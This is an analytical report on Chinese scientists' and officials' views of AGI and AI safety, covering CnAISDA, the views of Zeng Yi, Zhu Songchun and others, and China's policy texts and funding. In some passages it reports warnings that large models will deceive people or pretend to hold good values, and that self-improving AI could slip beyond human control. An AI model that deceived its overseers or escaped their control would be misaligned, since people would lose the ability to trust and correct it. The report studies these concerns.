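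In February 2025, Fu Ying defended the Chinese labs' practice of publishing model weights against Bengio's warnings. The London signatories called the safeguards on open-weight models fragile and wanted some releases held back for testing. Tsinghua's publication of that demand is better evidence of sincere concern than another appeal for global cooperation, because it endorsed, or at least tolerated, a possible limit on China's own industry.

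The statements are fairly strong evidence about the views of a small group. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu have signed the same kind of warning for years, under their own names and in Chinese, which is hard to explain as a passing courtesy to foreign colleagues. Four people from the labs signed once each, which shows only that some lab leaders were willing to accept the warnings in public.

### A Chinese safety institute

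Several of the same people helped create a Chinese organisation for AI safety. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to Singer and colleagues, the announcements made some Chinese experts want a counterpart. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing Academy of AI conference, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it.

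In July, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. At the United Nations in September, Zeng Yi showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, headed by Yao, hosted the launch. Fu Ying introduced the association to foreign readers in a newspaper article. Because it is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the government did not have to choose one over the others.

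The founding document of CnAISDA also echoes some of the language of the Dialogues. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted governments to be able to stop the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". The CnAISDA document calls for the international community to be able to curb their "proliferation and operation", for agreed red lines, and for early warning of systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It omits the measures that would have burdened Chinese companies most: mandatory registration, audits tied to market access and the demand for a third of research budgets.

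CnAISDA has little power of its own. Singer and colleagues found that it had no separate staff or budget in mid-2025, whereas Britain's institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Some of its members test models, but the association itself did not. It mainly represented China abroad and could also advise the government. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", an order reversed in the Chinese name.

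Singer and colleagues think that the founders are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The organisation has foreign contacts but no power over domestic labs, which fits this explanation. The founders may still gain influence from it, since a recognised body gives them regular access to officials. The Dialogues were only one influence on its creation, as the British and American institutes provided the model and the Party had already made AI safety a goal.

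Singer and colleagues called the July 2025 World AI Conference an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The association ran the conference's first plenary session on safety. At the session, according to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that the association had government support. The head of CAICT warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear technology. The session's most concrete result was the update to the industry's voluntary commitments.

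## Chinese scientists' disagreements over AGI and its dangers

The signatories of the Dialogues' statements do not represent all Chinese scientists, who disagree about whether today's language models lead to AGI and about how to handle machines that surpass people. A scientist's view on one question does not predict their view on the other. Zeng Yi, for example, is one of the scientists most worried about AI's dangers, yet he thinks language models are the wrong way to build advanced AI.

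### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

On 9 January 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng and one of its commentators. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gives excerpts in English.

Zeng distinguishes AGI from superintelligence more sharply than the lab founders do. He describes AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as a "life-like entity" that would surpass people in every respect and have its own consciousness. People might not understand its thoughts and actions, which would make it harder to control. Because it would be so capable, even a slight difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.

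Zeng expects the usual method of teaching values to fail at that point. Developers now ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Zeng gives no reason for this in the excerpts, but people can hardly rate actions they do not understand. His ideal is a system that develops empathy, altruism and moral intuition by itself.

This is the weakest part of Zeng's argument. He does not explain how anyone could tell a machine that had become altruistic from one that was pretending. Andrew Yao has warned, in a remark quoted by MIRI, that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. If he is right, it would be very hard to check whether a machine had met Zeng's ideal. Zeng also ties the danger too closely to consciousness, since a machine without it could still pursue a harmful goal.

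Zeng's policy advice doesn't depend on AI consciousness. He thinks that repeated testing and repair can deal with leaked data and disinformation, but that dealing with superintelligence will take an international institution and more time. He wants developers to keep their safeguards even when they make a model less capable. He also says countries with advanced AI, which would include China, have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

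Zeng speaks approvingly of the official formula on development and security, but he goes further by putting safety first. The Party's newspaper printed that view, but this does not make it policy. Zeng has held this view for years. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and MIRI quotes him telling the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term.

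### Two scientists who briefed the Politburo

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is a more surprising source of such a warning. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI before his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He had briefed the Politburo on AI three months before that.

Most of Zheng's speech was about systems that understand goals and make their own plans, and one slide dealt with safety. He argued that AI already shows some ability to improve itself. Once it controls its own training, he said, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also said that companies or countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.

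Liang Wenfeng hopes DeepSeek will achieve the self-improvement that Zheng fears. Zheng's warning applies as much to a race among Chinese companies as to one between countries.

Zheng was not one of the Dialogues' usual signatories, so his speech is some evidence that the concern has spread beyond them. But a single slide doesn't show that he is campaigning on the issue, or what he told the Politburo in April.

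Gao Wen, who led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018, has given a similar warning. *China's AI Industry*, from The Wire China, credits him with an influential 2021 paper on the potentially catastrophic consequences of unchecked AGI development. He directs a government-funded laboratory and advises the government on science programmes. Both men gave their known warnings after their sessions, so the Party's leaders may have chosen them for other reasons. Still, the leaders have had direct access to at least two scientists who take loss of control seriously.

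### Disagreement among the worried

Scientists who accept that advanced AI is dangerous favour different responses. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, drawing mostly on talks and articles in Chinese.

Huang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI, probably the same one as Gao's. The paper covers systems that people cannot interpret and machine "consciousness" that they cannot control, but its proposed remedies are muddled.

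Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later he said the right response was to speed up work on defences without slowing AI down, and compared this to building a stronger shield rather than blunting the spear. His academy has not produced much safety research, so it isn't clear who will develop these defences. He also seems to feel less urgency than Liang or Zheng, since he has long expected AGI around 2045.

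Zhou, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line that equal progress would make on a graph. The law is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit, but his laboratory does some of China's best testing for dangerous abilities. At the 2025 conference he also proposed five levels of AGI with safety standards for each, according to Concordia AI. At the fourth level, where AI outperforms 99% of experts in many fields, he wants systems to be able to reflect on their own conduct.

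Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, doubts that complete control of AI is possible. He argues that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control only when machines came close to human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were rudimentary. He was talking about the unreliability of neural networks, not about a machine that resists its makers. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

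### Zhu Songchun's objection

Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks the labs are taking entirely the wrong approach to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that nobody can achieve AGI by continuing to enlarge existing models. He compares China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

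Zhu wants an agent that can handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. It should set some of its own tasks, and values rather than data should drive it. This reverses the approach of language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text by doing one narrow task, predicting what comes next.

His evidence is Tongtong, the simulated child whose world grew from one room to a town. In the interview reproduced by Geopolitechs, he calls her the first AGI agent. She piled toys into shapes, learned to deal with a simulated family and went to kindergarten. In the town, a stray cat scratched a woman, and Tongtong had to go back and forth between different people to find out who was responsible for the cat.

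This suggests that an agent can combine physical and social tasks in a world its makers designed, but it does not show that Tongtong would work outside that world or solve the case of the cat better than an agent built on a language model. Zhu's group has also published its own test for AGI, so the same people made the agent, her world and the test. Testing her in an environment someone else built, with language-model agents attempting the same tasks, would provide much better evidence for his approach.

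In the same interview, Zhu rejects the view that Americans explore the frontier of AGI while China merely applies AI, because he thinks few of the people in industry who talk about AGI have researched it deeply. If he is right, the labs may be racing to build larger models without getting closer to AGI.

Zhu also takes the dangers of AI seriously. He thinks people fear large models because they trust neither the models' abilities nor their values, and he would build values into the agent from the start. Hannas and colleagues infer that this approach has political appeal, because the government finds language models hard to censor and might prefer an agent that had absorbed Party values. Zhu's remedy has the same gap as Zeng's, since someone would still have to check which values the agent had actually learned.

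### How the critiques have aged

Many other senior Chinese scientists also doubted language models. Hannas and colleagues collected critical remarks from them, including Tang Jie and Zhang Ya-Qin. They also searched for papers by Chinese researchers from 2021 onwards and selected 24 that address weaknesses keeping language models from reaching AGI.

The researchers conclude that major parts of China's AI community doubt that language models can reach AGI and are seeking other routes. The quotations support this better than the papers do, because people who build language models also study their weaknesses in order to fix them. For example, one of the 24 papers is by Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, and Yang later founded Moonshot AI. The researchers were also looking for examples of such work, so their list cannot show how common the doubts were.

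The study dates from January 2025, and some of the criticisms have aged badly.

| What critics said language models lacked | Who said it | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and logical reasoning | Zhu Songchun; Zheng Qinghua of Tongji University | Largely overtaken: models have passed the best people at olympiad mathematics |
| Learning new things without forgetting old ones | Zheng Qinghua | Still open: Liang Wenfeng says nobody has a good method for continual learning |
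| Knowing when they are wrong | Zheng Qinghua | Still a weakness: models go on making up false statements |
| Understanding of the physical world | Zhang Ya-Qin, Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun | Disputed: Liang expects to solve robotics last, with AI doing most of the work |
| Values of their own | Zhu Songchun | Still open, and no easier to check in other kinds of AI |

Language models have also begun to help design AI. Yu Huashen (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column for Sina Finance, describes a May 2026 paper from Meta in which agents built on language models devised, wrote and tested new model designs. Some matched the best human designs. This counts against the view that language models are a dead end, because they might help find the missing methods even if they never become AGI themselves.

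Zhu can reply that he only ruled out reaching AGI by making existing models larger. That claim may still be right, since much of the later progress came from training models to reason step by step and use software, not just from adding parameters. But it no longer gives much reason to expect AGI to be far away, because the labs have stopped relying on size alone. Liang or Tang shares each of the objections that have held up best, which concern continual learning and the physical world.

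### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Andrew Yao and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, among the signatories. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin.

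All three men had already signed statements at the Dialogues, but here they accepted a stronger demand, since a prohibition goes further than tests and red lines. Because they had signed before, their support is not evidence that concern had spread. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, which may include those of other Chinese scientists.

Zhang Peng was the only corporate leader who had signed among the eight leading AI companies that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI had.

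Three weeks before the call, Zhang Peng had said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to predict when it would arrive. The Express Tribune quotes him as expecting that AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 while "still falling far short in many areas". On that view, the prohibition would restrict Zhipu little for years. But it would affect Zhipu much sooner if superintelligence had Tang Jie's weaker meaning of AI that beats people in only some areas. The signature would mean more if Zhipu named an ability at which it would stop development.

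Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin do not seem to have publicly explained why they signed. Zeng's interview is the fullest argument by a Chinese scientist on the subject, and China Daily's editors mentioned the call in their introduction to it. But in the excerpts Zeng asks the world to slow down and does not endorse a prohibition. A senior Chinese legal scholar has proposed a more practical step, a law letting the central government pause AI systems that pose existential risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

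Some academics dismiss superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University, replies that industry does build up the idea through the media, but that dwelling on this distracts people from what superintelligence could mean for human existence.

### What the surveys can show

There appears to be no recent survey of Chinese AI researchers on AGI or catastrophe, so nobody can tell whether the typical researcher's views are closer to Zeng's, Zhu's or Liang's. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed opinion in China on AI with human-like general intelligence. But it came out in March 2023, days before GPT-4, so it cannot show what people think after three years of rapid progress.

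The closest thing to a survey of researchers is a poll of students who might become researchers. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Of these, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed.

The wider public seems similarly hopeful. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans. But the article warns that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that their optimism and fear can look the same to outsiders. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may embrace it to avoid being left behind.

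Neither figure measures belief in catastrophe. A student who saw a 5% chance of human extinction could still expect AI to do more good than harm. It would be far more useful to anonymously survey Chinese researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, asking when they expect AGI and how likely they think extinction is.

### Western warnings in Chinese

Chinese readers can easily find Western writing about these dangers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four recent works that expect superintelligence within a few years:

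- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls for an American government project to stay ahead.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building it.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks and possible defences.

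The last two drew more than 20 Chinese articles each and probably over a million views. Technology accounts on the messaging app WeChat provided the best coverage, and some major financial outlets also published articles. State-affiliated bodies showed less interest. The state-owned outlet The Paper covered two of the works, and a state-backed research institute discussed another.

In 85% of the sources, the writer took no position on the work. AI Frontiers interprets this as serious and sympathetic engagement, and many of the summaries were faithful and urgent. But a neutral summary shows only that an editor expected readers to be interested, and is weak evidence that the writer or the editor believed the forecast.

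Chinese editors often removed mentions of the rivalry with the United States. The rivalry is central to all four works, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. A financial news site translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

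The original texts are freely available in China and some writers discussed the rivalry openly, so AI Frontiers thinks editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state. They may have feared trouble, or judged that their readers cared more about technology than about geopolitics. Yu did discuss the rivalry in his August 2026 column in Sina Finance, writing that competition between great powers could lead them to deploy AI before it was safe and mentioning American chip controls.

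Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk has clearly borrowed a great deal from the West. Yu took nearly all his material from Western researchers and companies, and the petitions of 2023 and 2025 were American. But the concern is older than these works. In 2015 Huang was already writing about machines that surpass people, and the Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Ideas now also travel in both directions. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a panel on existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, and a Chinese commentary on the event appeared on several sites.

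Because of the cuts, most people who read about Amodei's views in a Chinese article also saw only his warning that people might lose control of AI, and not his argument that democracies must stay ahead of China. They had less reason to see the danger as an American argument for holding China back.

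## Whether official policy aims at AGI

Chinese policy on AI, including the few texts that mention AGI, is based on the official formula of planning development and security together (统筹发展和安全). This formula gives neither priority, whereas Zeng Yi would put safety first.

### The origin of the formula

The formula of planning development and security together comes from Xi Jinping's doctrine of national security. In April 2014, Xi told the first meeting of the Party's National Security Commission to attend to both, because development was the basis of security and security was a condition for development. He extended national security to 11 fields, including culture, technology, information and the environment. He called political security, which above all means the Party's hold on power, the root of national security. The Party Congress of October 2017 adopted the joint planning of development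 and security as a major principle of government, and the 2021 five-year plan devoted a whole part to it.

Chinese AI policy paired development with attention to risk from early on. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) told officials to develop AI vigorously while preparing for its risks. Article 3 of the generative AI rules that regulators issued in July 2023 gives development and security equal weight. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said agreement on how to balance the two was urgently needed, according to Geopolitechs (2025).

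The current five-year plan makes the formula one of six core principles for the whole economy. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, officials must "consolidate security in the course of development and pursue development in a secure environment". This treats the two aims as complementary and gives no rule for choosing between them, for example when an official has to decide whether a risky but profitable model may go on sale.

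Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait months for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules and approve a public launch. ChinaTalk cites this as a sign that Beijing will slow AI down to preserve control and social stability. For many other risks, officials let the technology spread first. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by a Stanford University project, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes the "trigger-based regulation" that the plan recommends for emerging industries. Under this approach, regulators tolerate uncertainty at first and step in quickly when a concrete danger appears.

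So Chinese policy tends to put political control before growth, and growth before less familiar risks until somebody gets hurt. This approach works for faulty delivery robots but poorly for losing control of an AI system, because the first serious case might be impossible to reverse.

### What "security" covers

Official plans for political control include using AI to watch the public. The 2017 plan says AI will detect changes in people's collective thinking and mood, and that it is irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for more AI in policing, early warning and the protection of national security. These passages treat AI as a security tool and don't suggest that it threatens the state.

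Control of speech is a related concern. Xinhua's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025) reports a call for a "clean and correct atmosphere" online at the Politburo's November 2025 study session on the internet. The American translators at CSET conclude from Xi's remarks that he sees AI more as a help than a danger to the Party's control of the internet.

Security also means not depending on foreign suppliers. The five-year plan calls for AI hardware and software that are "independent" and "controllable", meaning that no foreign government can cut China off. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks security drives this plan much more than it drove the previous one, which predated the sweeping American controls on chip exports.

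Finally, official policy addresses the safety of AI systems themselves. The 2025 AI Plus document tells officials to prevent harm from opaque models, false statements and bias. The five-year plan adds risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the only dangers the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

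These kinds of security can conflict, since a regulator worried about unsafe models has a reason to delay them, while a planner worried about American chip controls has a reason to hurry. An official can therefore speed up AI development in the name of security, so the second half of the formula restrains development less than it seems to in English.

### General AI in six policy texts

The table sets out how six important texts treat general AI (通用人工智能).

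| Text | General AI | What the text supports | Date | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | One phrase, in dispute | Basic theory, chips, talent, applications | World's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Developed countries in general |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Named | An "innovation ecosystem" | None | None |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | Named in the title | Computing power, data, algorithms, testing | None reported for AGI | None reported |
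| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Absent | Basic theory, chips, software, applications | None | None |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Absent | Adoption in six fields, with models, data and computing power to support it | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030; a "smart society" by 2035 | None |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Named once | Computing power, algorithms, data, adoption | None for AGI | "Fierce international competition", no country named |

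None of these texts sets a deadline for AGI or names the United States as a competitor. Chinese planners often avoid naming the United States even where they plainly have it in mind, so that omission means little. The lack of a deadline is more significant, because the same officials readily set dates for other AI goals.

The disputed phrase in the 2017 plan is the last item in the first of eight research topics. The English version that DigiChina hosts reads "common AI data models and theories", while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* uses "general artificial intelligence". Another passage comes closer to describing machines that match people, with a goal of systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but in these systems people and machines work together. The drafters also wanted a "first-mover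 advantage", though in AI as a whole rather than AGI specifically. Spending was modest. According to ChinaTalk, a much-publicised national AI project divided about $300 million among dozens of small studies.

In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to value the development of general AI, build an ecosystem for innovation around it and guard against risks. State newspapers then explained the term in different ways. Heide found that *Economic Daily* defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which describes more than a versatile tool. A couple of months later, according to ChinaTalk, a *People's Daily* article contrasted general-purpose AI, which it described as being in its early stages, with specialised AI. *People's Daily* speaks for the Party more directly, so its milder explanation deserves more weight. But the disagreement suggests that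 the leaders had not given the newspapers a precise definition.

The city of Beijing issued its measures within weeks. It planned to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to give priority to the city's developers of large models. It would also look for spare capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine founding members would share training data, and independent bodies would test models. Developers of models able to influence public opinion on a large scale would need a security assessment. The city also wanted research on "intent alignment", meaning making AI do what its users intend.

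The Jamestown Foundation adds that the measures encouraged "exploring new paths" to AGI through robots and systems modelled on the brain. They also promoted uses in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Of the six texts, this one commits the most specific resources to general AI. But it is a city's policy, and much of what it offers would help any company that trains large models, whether or not it wants AGI.

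### The April 2025 study session

On 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world, Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. The title of Xinhua's official account, *Persist in Being Self-Reliant, Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications* (2025), sums up its two main messages. Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and foundational software. He said China must "win superiority" in AI and face its weaknesses honestly. He listed means of support, including tax policy, government purchasing and education, but the account gives no sums. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks" without saying which ones.

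The account of the session does not mention AGI, and specialists disagree about what that implies. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the researcher Kristy Loke concludes that China thinks it can win the competition through adoption and does not need to race to AGI. Triolo instead thinks the leadership fears falling behind and wants supremacy in AI. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thinks policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safeguards. The Jamestown Foundation calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable goal.

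Helen Toner of CSET noticed that the account doesn't mention language models, reasoning models or agents either. She thinks the choice of speaker, Zheng Nanning, an older computer vision specialist, also suggests little interest in the newest developments. But the government was already regulating language models and celebrating DeepSeek, so the account leaves out a technology the government clearly cared about. The omission of AGI is therefore weak evidence that the government is indifferent to it, and even weaker evidence that the government endorses it.

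The call for better basic theory doesn't show whether official policy aims at AGI. Researchers pursuing AGI would want better theory, but so would a government that only wanted to keep its factories from depending on American software. Xi's emphasis on applications is easier to interpret because he explained that he wanted to take advantage of China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and huge market.

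### AI Plus

AI Plus (人工智能+) is the government's programme for using AI throughout the economy and society. The Premier's work report mentioned it in 2024, and the State Council set out the details in August 2025. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

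The Jamestown Foundation links these targets to AGI, but the document does not support this. Its list of smart devices includes phones, home appliances and wearable gadgets, so a country could get most of the way to 90% by selling ordinary consumer goods that contain AI. The Jamestown Foundation also writes that the State Council wants companies with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", while CSET's translation refers only to companies based on AI.

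The document leaves room for AGI research. The State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration", new model designs and very large computing clusters, and encourages talented people to explore AI's "uncharted territories". Researchers trying to build AGI could apply for money under any of these headings, but so could researchers trying to make a cheaper chatbot, and nothing in the text gives AGI priority.

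Local officials have copied the adoption targets. In its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the Chongqing Municipal People's Government promises an adoption rate of more than 90% by 2030 and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Beijing has given Chongqing no similar target for AGI. An official there can show superiors how many clinics and factories use AI, but would struggle to show that the city had brought AGI closer.

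China's state planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would deepen AI Plus through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the agency will prioritize uses such as mining, work at heights and disaster response. More than 30 national bases already help companies test AI products. The agency says AI penetration in key industries is over 80%, but this figure is hard to interpret without a definition of penetration, since a factory might count if it has a single camera checking for defects.

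### One phrase in the five-year plan

General AI returned to national policy in March 2026. The five-year plan's chapter on computing power, algorithms and data encourages work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

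Costigan, in the same forum, takes the term in its weaker sense of "general-purpose AI", but it more probably refers to a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. The plan's next sentence treats general-purpose language models as already existing and needing coordinated development, and officials would hardly tell researchers to explore pathways towards something they already had. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) also supports this reading, because the state news agency's own English version uses "artificial general intelligence".

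The wording also closely resembles Beijing's measures from three years earlier, in which the "new paths" involved robots and brain-like systems. If the national planners meant the same thing, they were keeping alternatives to language models open, as Zhu Songchun had long urged. On that reading, the phrase would give little support to a lab such as DeepSeek, which wants to reach AGI through language models and agents.

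The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan infers that policymakers see AGI as a longer-term goal. This is reasonable, though the five-year plan contains no promise to reach AGI by 2030 either. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's "extraordinary measures" to support leading technologies. The phrase covers quantum technology and other fields as well as AI, so it isn't specific to AGI.

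### Money and computing power

No public budget shows what the Chinese state spends on AGI. Known programmes give only a rough idea of the proportions.

The clearest case of support for AGI itself is Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It opened in 2020, backed by the city and two national ministries, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. The Chinese Academy of Sciences added a centre for AGI software in 2024. Shanghai started a programme in April 2025 that divides AGI into fields such as robotics, science and brain-inspired AI. Anhui province and Inner Mongolia held competitions in general AI in December 2023, and Anhui offered some winners subsidies worth millions. Both competitions had "innovation application" in their titles, and most entrants were probably using existing models.

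One national programme that funded AGI was very small. After the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain implants. ChinaTalk reports that the ministry wanted data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

The sums for AI in general are much larger. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support over five years. Zhipu's chief executive helped chair the launch, but the money is also for chips, robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing. Much of it is in loans, which suit companies with customers better than labs with uncertain ideas. Triolo adds that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though many of those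 firms have nothing to do with AI.

State investors have since put roughly 28 billion yuan into the second funding round of DeepSeek, a company that openly pursues AGI. That is almost 3% of the amount the Bank of China pledged. ChinaTalk's view that nobody in China was betting heavily on AGI predates this investment and looks too sceptical now. But the investment doesn't show that the state wants AGI, because DeepSeek also sells cheap models that help AI spread through industry.

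China has abundant computing power, but it is dispersed. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) puts national capacity for AI at 2,185 exaflops (2,185 quintillion calculations per second) in June 2026. If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, that equals roughly two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 20,000 or so that Liang said DeepSeek had would be about 1% of that. The total includes private companies' chips, which the state could not simply reassign.

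Under the five-year plan, the government will keep building a national network that sends work to underused data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says this is an attempt to get more out of scarce chips after local governments built too many data centres with too little thought. Such a network is good at running thousands of separate jobs for hospitals and factories, but much less suited to training one enormous model, which needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips in one place. The plan includes only feasibility studies for clusters of that size.

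Subsidies mostly reward companies for using AI, especially on Chinese hardware. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products when the government compares bids. Some data centres with Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for power. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* has a target of 1,000 model enterprises that other companies can copy. These measures could help AGI research by strengthening the chip industry, but officials can justify them without believing in AGI.

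### Useful AI or AGI?

In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) argues that Beijing wants to embed AI in the economy as fast as possible and is not competing for AGI. He cites the April 2025 study session and the 2024 meeting of the national legislature, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes more cautiously that, in the 2026 plan, Beijing puts widespread use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. The Chinese trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) likewise describes applications as the core of AI Plus, and says competition has moved from model performance to whole industries.

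The Politburo's 2023 sentence on AGI, the city measures that followed and the phrase in the five-year plan are evidence that Beijing cares about AGI. Excitement over ChatGPT could explain the two texts from 2023, but not the government's backing of Zhu's institute two years before ChatGPT existed, or the planners' return to the idea in 2026, when the novelty had gone. Gao Wen's article in *People's Daily* in February 2025 is further evidence. Gao, who had briefed the Politburo in 2018, wrote that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers.

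The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is a top priority within a wider state plan. It says that adoption earns money and public support, while advanced research gives China control of the technology, and that each helps the other. In October 2026, the head of the state's AGI institute hosted a programme explaining AI Plus to the public, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). This fits Jamestown's argument, but it could equally mean that even AGI researchers now have to promote applications.

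More of the evidence counts against this view. The Politburo used the term AGI in public in 2023, but it does not appear in the official account of the April 2025 session, in AI Plus or in the 2026 work report. A government hiding its pursuit of AGI would not have put the term in a published five-year plan, so secrecy is a weak explanation for these omissions, even though open talk of a race could provoke tighter American controls. The Jamestown Foundation also expected more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability, but the plan's chapters on AI set no number for either.

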